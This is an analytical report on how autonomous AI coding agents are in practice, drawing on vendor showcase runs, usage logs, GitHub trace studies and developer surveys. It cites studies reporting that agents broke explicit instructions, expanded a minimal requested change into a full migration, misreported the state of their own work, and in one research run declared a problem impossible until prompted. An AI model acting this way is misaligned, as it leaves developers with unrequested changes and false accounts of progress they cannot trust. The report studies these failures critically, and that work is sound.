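The factors alone don't show who or what did the work. When Lu posted his factors, he joked that he had used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he seemingly hadn't used AI. Days later, Lu published a technical account in which he wrote that Cognition's coding agent, Devin, had helped throughout.

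kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, summarises that account. Lu used a known method and the same open-source program as the 2020 team, CADO-NFS. Devin agents helped to move the demanding parts to GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and to speed up the code, tune its settings and organise the computation. By Lu's estimate, this made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known version. The whole calculation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000, although Lu says in a passage quoted on Hacker News that it ran on spare capacity.

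The main calculation took about two weeks, but most of that time was GPUs doing arithmetic. Nobody has published how long the agents worked or how often Lu corrected them. Weis has disclosed even less, writing on his page only that he factored the number "with Claude". Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, adds that Weis used idle GPUs. Weis may also have learned from Lu's account, which came out ten days before his result.

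An expert from the 2020 team told Scientific American that RSA-260 was "certainly feasible", though not easy, with roughly three times the computation needed for RSA-250. The two records therefore show that agents helped improve difficult, specialised software enough to set records in a field where wrong answers can be reliably detected, but not that agents did something people couldn't.

### Missing failures and missing details

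Companies choose which runs to publish, and they seldom say how many they tried. Suppose an agent completes one in ten large projects of some kind. A company that tries 20 such projects has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). If each attempt costs $20,000, a success costs $200,000 on average, but the company could truthfully report that the successful run cost $20,000.

How much this matters depends on the claim. One success is enough to show that something is possible, and luck alone can't produce a compiler that can build Linux. But a customer wants to know how often a run will succeed, and a published success provides almost no evidence of that.

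Some companies do report failures. Carlini described the weaker results of earlier models, and Lin the discarded designs. Lin also said Cursor had wanted to use OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite test, but dropped it after "runaway spirals" that the company had no time to fix. Anthropic gives the crash diagnosis as an example of its most open-ended category of work. It put Claude's success rate in that category at 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A Claude model graded the sessions, so the exact figure is doubtful, but it suggests that nearly a quarter of them went less well than the one Anthropic chose to describe.

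The reports also leave out much of what a reader would need to compare them:

| Work | Running time | Estimated human working time | People's part during the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5's application | Over 30 hours | Not given | "Minimal oversight" | Not given |
| Cursor's browser | Close to a week | Not given | None, according to Truell | Not given |
| Anthropic's compiler | Two weeks | Not given | Carlini wrote and improved tests | Just under $20,000 |
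| Anthropic's 800 fixes | Not given | Four years | An engineer supervised | Not given |
| Crash diagnosis | About two hours | Two to three days | An engineer set the task | Not given |
| RSA-260 | About two weeks, mostly arithmetic | Not given | Not given | About $414,000 of computing |

The most useful addition would be a log of everything people did, including changes to the tests and prompts during the run, because small interventions can decide the outcome. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* describes a week-long research run, costing about $100,000, in which Claude looked for a better attack on a standard encryption method. The run was almost entirely autonomous, but Claude several times failed to engage with the problem or declared it impossible, and a person had to prompt it to keep trying. The prompts were short and contained little cryptography, but the run might well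 have stopped early without them.

A company could deal with the selection problem by announcing the task, the budget and the test of success before it starts, and then reporting every attempt. Ideally, outsiders would choose the tasks and keep the tests hidden. Publishing the code would let other people look for faults that the tests missed, and a follow-up some months later could show whether anyone still uses the software and how much work it took to maintain. None of this would be expensive compared with the runs themselves.

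## Usage logs: how long agents work and how often people step in

Usage logs cover ordinary work as well as the runs that companies choose to publish. In February 2026 Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. The resulting paper, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time, far less than the many hours of showcase runs. The company still concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

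### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic measured how long turns last. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The change came among the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, so perhaps one session in 250 contained a turn that long. The 99.9th percentile has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is because the number of users doubled in a few weeks and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. Either change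 could shorten the longest turns without any change in what Claude can do.

Two outside groups have published similar measurements. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses almost 18,000 sessions collected from developers of public projects who agreed to share their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies whose engineering work Jellyfish tracks.

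| Source | Whose Claude Code sessions | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers of public projects | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Jellyfish's client companies | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish's figures are higher partly because of how it measures the length of a turn. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so a median of one minute means only that most turns began and ended within the same minute. The figures also include idle time. One agent in the data ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish.

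The longest 0.1% of agent turns produced fewer commits per minute than the shortest 90%. They produced about 20 times as many commits each, which is why Jellyfish Research calls long-running agents more productive, but they lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn. They could still be a good use of a person's time, because in 83% of them the person was active for no more than 30% of the turn.

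Turn lengths can't be compared directly with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, because time horizons are measured in human working time rather than the agent's running time. Turn lengths can even fall as models improve. Anthropic sells a version of Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the turn consisted entirely of writing. A time horizon also depends on the model succeeding, whereas a 45-minute turn counts in full even if the user discards the result.

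### Approvals, interruptions and corrections

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic explains both trends by suggesting that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions probably trusted the tool more than those who stopped using it.

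Approval rates also depend heavily on the product's settings. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which spares users most approval requests, the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that manual review can become a habit. Auto-approval rates after this change will be a poor measure of trust, because many users will have left the default in place.

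Anthropic used Claude to examine nearly a million individual actions taken through its API. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which inflates these figures, but they also leave out any review that a customer's staff may do later, where Anthropic can't see it.

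People usually correct agents in their next message rather than by interrupting. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. After about another 46% of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, so people pushed back about half the time. These developers may be unusually demanding, since they are early adopters who publish their logs, but they pushed back about as often whether the agent wrote all of the code or only some of it.

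Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what people object to. They used an LLM to search 20,574 sessions for cases in which a developer pushed back, and kept 16,118 cases, about four for every five sessions. Some of the sessions come from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' collection, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

In 38% of the cases, the agent broke an explicit instruction. One developer asked only to allow empty values in a single database column, and the agent expanded this minimal change into a full migration. In 27%, the agent misread what the developer wanted, often because the request was vague, and in 23% it misreported the state of its own work. A case could fall into several categories. About 90% of cases took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The overall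 rate of such problems fell over time, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them.

### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic calls the gap between what its models can handle and what they do in practice a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it reports that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas sudden jumps at each model release would be expected if ability were the only limit. It also reports that among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

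If there is a large overhang, usage understates what agents can do, which strengthens the argument from adoption. Users may instead be holding back because agents make mistakes, in which case current usage roughly matches how reliable current models are.

The steady growth is inconclusive, because improvements to the harness could lengthen turns between model releases and users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. The growth may also have been less steady than it seems. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a dip in the February chart when the user base doubled and a recovery when Opus 4.6 came out. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, then settled at around 90 minutes, within the range for Opus 4.6.

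The staff figures fit the alternative at least as well. People stepped in less as Claude got better at hard tasks, as we would expect if they had been stepping in because of its mistakes. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The approval requests are better evidence of an overhang. If users approve 97% of them, most of the waiting achieves nothing. Anthropic also says that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, though keener users may have been more likely to adopt it. But long tasks may still need supervision, even with a 97% approval rate. If refusals occurred at random, a task with 50 requests would have only a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰)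 of finishing without a refusal.

Many turns are also short because the request is small, so a 20-second turn doesn't necessarily mean that the user distrusts the agent or that the model is weak. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 18% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, and 13% asked for routine operations such as making a commit.

People probably do approve too many individual actions by hand, but most of their corrections to the results seem necessary. Anthropic's claim is therefore convincing when it comes to letting agents act without approving each step, but much less convincing when it comes to letting them decide whether their work is good enough.

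### The heaviest users

OpenAI's staff show how much more people can use agents when they have no usage limits, plenty of training and colleagues who share what works. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex logs for OpenAI and found that on 11 June 2026 the median employee using Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

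In the week before that date, 89% of users inside OpenAI ran at least two agents at once, and 29% ran five or more. Only about a third of users outside the company ever ran two at once. Since outsiders can use the same product, this gap gives some support to the idea of an overhang. But it could also reflect the unusual skills and work of OpenAI's staff, who don't pay for what they use.

These running times include waiting, because Johnston and colleagues count any gap of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as active time. For example, a 25-minute wait for a test counts as 25 minutes of work. They leave out runs that a script starts.

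They also estimated the size of the tasks people request. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours. In May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures count requests whether or not Codex completed them, so they measure how much people ask for, not how often Codex succeeds. They also rise when people use Codex more, even if the requests are no larger. If only 0.3% of requests were that large, 26% of people who sent 100 requests in a month would make at least one.

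A small model, gpt-5-mini, estimated the hours. Johnston and colleagues tested it on 1,000 programming-contest problems, where its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That suggests it can distinguish easy problems from hard ones, but contest problems are short and self-contained, so they are a poor test of whether a request would take a day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) warns that the thresholds are "directional rather than exact".

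Use of Cursor is similarly concentrated. Cursor reports that the top 10% of its users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. Among its most engaged users, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

Cursor's data also suggest that following up with an agent makes a conversation more likely to end in merged code. About a third of single-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, and teams merged 67% of those pull requests. Over 80% of conversations with 12 or more turns led to one, and teams merged 59% of those. So roughly 22% of the shortest conversations ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the longest. People may be more willing to continue a conversation that is going well, which would explain part of the difference.

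### Who plans and who does the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines how people and Claude Code divided the work in about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and identified whether the person or the agent made each one. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

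Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. *TraceLab* (2026), a separate study of Claude and Codex sessions, found about 11 tool calls per request. In a typical session, therefore, a person keeps control of the plan and gives the agent a series of fairly small tasks, although about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and about 12 in expert sessions. Success also rose with expertise. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if Claude judges that the person achieved their aim and the record contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

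| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up with no code written, among sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. But Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make the user look like a novice and exaggerate the effect of expertise.

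Knowing how to code mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, and people in other jobs in 29%. If the agent constantly needed a programmer to step in, the gap should be much wider. This is good evidence that Claude does most of the programming itself but still depends on people for knowledge of the problem.

The same study reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. According to a footnote, this counts the hours Claude Code was running, not the time people spent typing to it. A few people who run several agents all day could also raise the average well above most users' hours.

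Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code exclude sessions that a script starts with nobody present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. These sessions could include some of the most independent work agents do, so the studies may understate autonomy.

### A success rate judged by Claude

The most impressive figure from Anthropic's logs is the 76% success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The standard is fairly strict, because a session counts as a success only if Claude clearly succeeded without corrections.

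A Claude model graded the sessions based only on what happened in them. If the agent wrongly reported that a fault was fixed and the engineer didn't notice until the next day, the grading model could easily count the session as a success. False reports of this kind made up nearly a quarter of the problems that Tang and colleagues found. If Claude really succeeded in 60% of sessions, and the grading model passed all of those and 40% of the failures, the reported success rate would be 76%.

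However, a constant bias in the judge is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 26%. The bias might have grown if newer models write more convincing reports of failed work, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. But the company also says that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, including on the hardest tasks. This evidence comes from people's behaviour rather than the judge's ratings, although staff may also have started to check less carefully.

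LLM judges don't generally seem to overrate sessions by much. Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rate sessions from 0 to 100, and its average was 73, while people who rated a sample of 100 sessions averaged 78. But those people also worked from session records, so they could miss the same hidden faults as the LLM.

Baumann and colleagues also compared the sessions with the code that developers later committed. Although 87.5% of sessions received a rating of at least 50, only 59% of the code the agents wrote was committed. Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing. Some of the deleted code was probably temporary and no longer needed, but a judge reading only the conversation can't tell how much.

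## Traces of coding agents on GitHub

Most usage logs belong to companies that sell agents, but anyone can look for agents' work in public projects on GitHub. Agents often sign their changes or leave settings files behind. Researchers who counted these traces estimated that 22% to 29% of established public projects had used a coding agent by February 2026. By GitHub's own count, agents started more than 40% of all pull requests in September 2026, but outsiders can't repeat that count. There is less evidence about what happened to the code afterwards, and the most detailed study covers only pull requests from before August 2025.

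### How researchers detect agents

The most precise trace is a signature in the commit that ties the agent to a specific change. Commits made with Claude Code, for example, normally end with a line that names Claude as co-author. But developers can turn the line off, and some projects have instructions telling the agent never to sign. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, report that more than 40% of projects with some trace of an agent had no trace in their commits. Developers on those projects may be hiding the agent's work, or they may have set up an agent and hardly used it.

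Account names are also easy to search for. Devin, for example, opens pull requests from its own account. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* ranks accounts by the pull requests they opened in 30 days, with 88,943 for Copilot and 2,847 for Devin. Searching by account name misses pull requests that agents open under their users' names. Researchers also have to exclude older bots that don't use AI, such as Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project relies on and opened 403,000 pull requests in the same 30 days.

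Configuration files show that somebody prepared a project for an agent, but not that the agent wrote anything. Claude Code, for instance, reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. About 20% of projects with such files exclude all of them from the shared code, but researchers can often detect this because the list of excluded files is public. Users of another agent, Aider, often put its instructions in CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for rules meant for people, so Robbes and colleagues ignore it.

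Some agents also give their branches a standard name or attach a label to their pull requests. In October 2025, a search of GitHub found about 2.3 million matches for the "codex" label but only 305 commits with Codex's co-author address. Claude Code had 2.7 million co-authored commits but only about 21,000 branches. A study that counted only commits or only branches would have missed most of one agent's work.

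These markers can also disappear without warning. According to Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents*, an index of agent activity, the marker on Codex's pull requests stopped appearing in November 2025. Any count that still relied on it would show a decline in the use of Codex, one of the most popular agents, even if people were using it as much as before. Amplifying now estimates Codex's activity from the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens, which presumably leaves out much of the work developers do with Codex on their own computers.

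False alarms seem to be much rarer than misses. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests that their rules flagged, and judged 0.5% to 1% clearly wrong and about 3% borderline. The samples came only from projects with traces in both files and commits, where a mistake is less likely, so the error rate may be higher elsewhere. Nobody can measure misses this way, because an agent's unsigned change looks just like a person's.

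### Adoption in established and new projects

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 public projects for traces of 63 agents, using nearly 200 detection rules. Each project had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and somebody had worked on it in the previous three months. These conditions exclude most of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects, including nearly all abandoned experiments and homework.

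On 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the projects had agent files. Of the rest, 11.5% had commits or pull requests by agents, so 22.2% of all the projects had at least one of these traces. Allowing for hidden commits raises the estimate to 28.7%.

In June the same team published *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), which applied the rules to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and updated the figures for the older projects.

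| Public projects | When measured | Share with agent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Established | October 2025 | 15–19% |
| Established | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Established | April 2026 | 26–33% |
| Created after August 2025 | April 2026 | 72–76% |

Even the higher estimates may be too low, because they assume that developers hide agent commits equally often in projects with and without agent files. But developers who keep their agent files private are more likely to hide their agent commits too. Among the new projects, 77% of those with published agent files had visible agent commits, compared with 58% of those with private ones.

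A single file or commit counts as adoption, so these shares include projects that barely use agents. In over half of the established projects with traces, agents had signed no more than 5% of commits, while in about a fifth they had signed more than 20%. New projects use agents more heavily, with 41% of those with traces having agent signatures on more than 20% of their commits.

The figure for new projects probably overstates how many people who start software projects use agents. A project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months to get into the sample, which is much easier with an agent. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and the people who make them would naturally use agents themselves.

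The established projects are better evidence that serious developers use agents, because the busiest of them adopt agents most often. Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 31% of projects in the top tenth by number of pull requests and in 8% of those in the bottom tenth. Part of this gap may arise because a project counts as an adopter if even one contributor adds a file, which is more likely when there are 50 contributors than when there are a few. Still, large projects adopt agents at least as often as small ones, which suggests that agents are not used only by hobbyists.

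### Classifying the code itself

Another way to find AI-written code is to judge it by its style, which works even when the code is not labeled as AI-written. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to do this for Python functions, the self-contained blocks that make up a program. Their human-written examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one LLM describe each human-written function in English and a second LLM write a new function from the description. They therefore trained the classifier on pairs of functions that did much the same thing, one written by a human and the other by an LLM.

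The classifier had an AUC of 0.964 on functions it hadn't seen before, which means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. Real code is harder to classify than these test cases because people edit what the AI gives them. However, the estimated AI share was about zero in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, as it should if the classifier works.

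The preprint estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by American developers in December 2024. The final version, published in *Science* in January 2026, put the figure at 29%. Corvinus University, where one of the researchers works, also dates that figure to the end of 2024. The study covers 2019 to 2024, before most coding agents came out, so the 29% must come almost entirely from autocomplete and chatbots.

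The study therefore provides little evidence about agents but is a useful check on the companies' figures. Its researchers, who had no stake in Google's October 2024 figure of over 25%, found a similar share in public code at about the same time. The two measures differ because Google's covers its private code in many languages.

The Complexity Science Hub, which led the research, titled its announcement *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, but the text more carefully describes developers creating these functions "with the support of AI systems". The classifier gives each function a single label, so it can't show whether the developer accepted the code unread or rewrote half of it.

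The share also varied widely between groups. By the preprint's estimate, AI wrote 41% of the code from American developers who had just joined GitHub and 28% of the code from the most experienced. The estimate for China was 11.7%, though many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee, which the study didn't cover.

### GitHub's own count

GitHub can see far more than outside researchers because private projects make up about 82% of what it hosts, according to *GitHub*, a Heise news report on the company's 2025 figures. The company published its annual report, *Octoverse*, in October 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

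These figures imply that other pull requests increased too. In March, agents started about 18 million of roughly 108 million pull requests, leaving 90 million others. In September, there were up to 275 million pull requests, and as many as 165 million had no detected agent. Agents that GitHub can't detect probably started some of these. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the company treats the 40% as a minimum.

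EconoTimes reports that the activity totals in *Octoverse* "generally include public and private repositories". The word "generally" leaves some doubt about the 40% figure, but 110 million is almost certainly too many for public projects alone. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counted about 2.1 million pull requests with agent markers in public projects in the week to 25 October, or roughly 9 million a month.

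Since most of the pull requests are presumably private, outsiders can't check GitHub's share directly. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also sells Copilot, so it benefits when agents look popular. But the count includes its competitors' agents. In Amplifying's public data, Claude Code opened about 1.6 million pull requests in that October week, while Copilot's agent opened about 13,000.

Counts of public projects alone give lower shares, but they don't agree. Amplifying found agent markers on 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to 27 September, but put the share at 21% by 31 October. Some of that drop may be real, as Claude Code's pull requests fell by 16% in one week. But a fall of a third in five weeks seems too large to be entirely real, and Amplifying describes its tracker as a preview. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that across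 a million critical open-source repositories, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Agents are evidently spreading through important public software too, but from a much lower level than GitHub's total suggests.

GitHub's total also includes pull requests of every quality. It counts a bank's security fix the same as an unsolicited change that someone's agent sent to a stranger's project. Unsolicited changes like these have become a nuisance. In its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (GitHub, 2026), GitHub acknowledged that rapid growth in contributions had strained several communities, and said it now lets projects limit how many pull requests some users have open at once. A growing number of pull requests is therefore weak evidence of useful work unless projects also accept them.

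### Whether projects accepted and kept the code

Two studies examine this with data from *AIDev* (2026), a collection of nearly a million agent pull requests. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from projects with more than 100 stars. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the counts in the two papers.

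| Author of the pull request | Merged (Kraishan) | Merged (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | Reverted within 90 days of merging (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 90% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 43% | 69% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | – | 11.5% |

In both studies, projects merged more than 70% of the agents' pull requests. That overall rate depends heavily on Codex, which opened about two-thirds of the pull requests. The rates for the other four agents differ by more than ten percentage points between the studies, partly because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked only at Python projects and left out pull requests that were still open.

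Acceptance rates also depend on when an agent opens its pull request. Codex's users tend to correct its work in private and open a pull request once they are satisfied, while Copilot opens one at the start and makes its corrections in public. Robbes and colleagues report that in October 2025 a tracking site listed merge rates of 87% for Codex and 63% for Copilot. Copilot's rate was 93% when pull requests still marked as drafts were excluded. So the gap between the two agents in Kraishan's data may have little to do with the quality of their code.

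For each merged pull request, Kraishan looked at every commit made in the next 90 days to the file that the pull request had changed most. The pull request counted as reverted if any of those commit messages described a revert, which undoes an earlier change. By this measure, projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people.

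The method misses cases where somebody quietly rewrote the code. As Kraishan describes it, the method could also count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, which would make frequently changed files look worse regardless of who wrote the code.

Kraishan's comparison with people is also loose, because the human pull requests came from 810 projects that supplied only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests. Codex's revert rate is based on 17,756 merged pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from projects with no human sample. If those projects are less active, Codex would have a low revert rate even with code of ordinary quality.

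Kraishan measured later rewriting as the number of follow-up commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the original change. The median was 5.3 for people and 0.5 for Claude Code, but nearly all of this apparent tenfold advantage in stability comes from the size of the changes. Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, while a person's changed 52, so multiplying the medians gives roughly two or three follow-up commits for both. The other agents needed about as much follow-up work per line as people did, or less.

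Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, checking how often each group introduced a defect that somebody later had to fix. The agents did about as well as people or slightly better, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

Neither study shows that agents program as well as people, because agents were given different work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that projects generally accepted narrow changes more readily than ones that required a broad understanding of the code. If developers give agents the easy jobs, equal defect rates mean only that agents do easy jobs about as reliably as people do the whole range of jobs. That would still be useful, and the equal rates are evidence against the claim that agents were filling popular projects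 with code that soon had to be removed.

Both studies are also old by the standards of this field. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, when GitHub's remote agent was about ten weeks old. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025, shortly before the models improved sharply. AI World reports that projects have since rejected a smaller share of agents' contributions, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how the code held up after merging. Better models should have made reverts rarer, but reviewers now face many more pull requests and may check each one less carefully.

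### How much a person directed

These studies strengthen the argument from adoption because they don't depend on vendors' claims. Thousands of projects use agents and accept much of the agents' work, even though these projects have no product to promote. Anyone who doubts the public counts can repeat them. Kraishan has released code for this purpose, as have Robbes and colleagues.

But a trace, like the share of code written by AI, doesn't show how closely a person supervised the work. The developer's instructions are usually missing from the public record. The main exception is when somebody assigns a written issue to an agent, because the issue is then the instruction. Codex keeps a detailed log of each task and links to it from the pull request, but outsiders can't open the log.

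Pull requests are a little more informative when the discussion is public. In one example from *AIDev*, Copilot opened a pull request, a person reviewed it, and Copilot addressed the comment in a further commit. Where Kraishan had review records, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 reviews from people and 0.43 requests for changes. Only about 5% of Codex's pull requests had such records. Developers may have merged some of the others with almost no review, and had probably reviewed others privately before the pull request existed. In a one-person project, the same developer may instruct the agent, correct it and merge the result, leaving only an accepted pull request in the public record.

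## Developers' estimates and randomised trials

Developers can report things that public repositories don't show, such as how closely they directed an agent and whether they think it saved time. Nine in ten professional developers said in mid-2026 that they used coding agents every week, and in another survey the typical technical worker thought AI had made their work up to twice as valuable. But developers' estimates can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's randomised trial of early 2025. METR's later trial suggests a modest gain from newer tools, but METR considers that result unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

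### How many developers use agents, and for how much of their code

JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It set quotas for each region and weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Use of Claude Code alone reached 39%, up from 18% in January.

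JetBrains sells its own agent and builds rival agents into its editors, so it benefits if agents look popular. However, it also published the unflattering figure that only about 9% of developers use JetBrains' AI products at work. The weighting corrects for having too many JetBrains customers in the sample, but not for people who like AI being more willing to answer questions about it.

Many of these weekly users still write much of their code themselves. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), they estimated that agents had fully generated an average of about 47% of the code they produced for work in the past month. They had written about 38% with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. These averages add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges, such as 1% to 20%, and JetBrains counted each range as its midpoint. If a developer's true shares were 90%,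 5% and 5%, JetBrains would record them as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%. Scaled down to total 100%, the averages are roughly 42%, 34% and 24%.

Only about 22% of developers said agents generated more than 80% of their code, the share Anthropic reports for its whole company. About a third of developers in China, Japan and South Korea said this, compared with 16% in Europe and the UK. Developers who mainly use C or C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand.

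Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) also contains a figure of 42%, but it includes code that people wrote with a lot of help from AI, while the similar JetBrains figure covers only code that agents wrote outright. In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the past year. It asked what share of the code they committed or contributed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools", and the 979 who answered gave an average of 42% for 2025. If Sonar had put this question to JetBrains' respondents in mid-2026, the average would presumably have been much higher.

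Sonar sells software that checks code for faults, and its most quoted findings suit that business. It reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. That figure counts everyone who chose an answer short of "completely agree", including those who somewhat agreed that they trust it. Sonar also says that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code, but careful teams may simply be more likely to buy checking tools. A more informative result is that 38% of developers found AI-generated code harder to review than a colleague's, while 27% found it easier.

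A third survey, by Hanover Research for the software company New Relic, covered 200 technology decision-makers at larger American companies that already used AI in software engineering, according to EconoTimes.

| Survey | Who answered | What the share covers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Professional developers worldwide | Own code last month, fully generated by agents | About 47% on average |
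| Sonar, October 2025 | People who had used AI at work | Own code in 2025, generated or significantly assisted by AI | 42% on average |
| New Relic, published June 2026 | Managers at companies using AI | Organisation's weekly code, generated or significantly refactored by AI | 67% of managers chose 51–75% |

No average of these numbers would describe the industry, and none of the three surveys measured any code. Two developers who each accept a hundred lines from an agent and rewrite thirty could reasonably classify the result differently.

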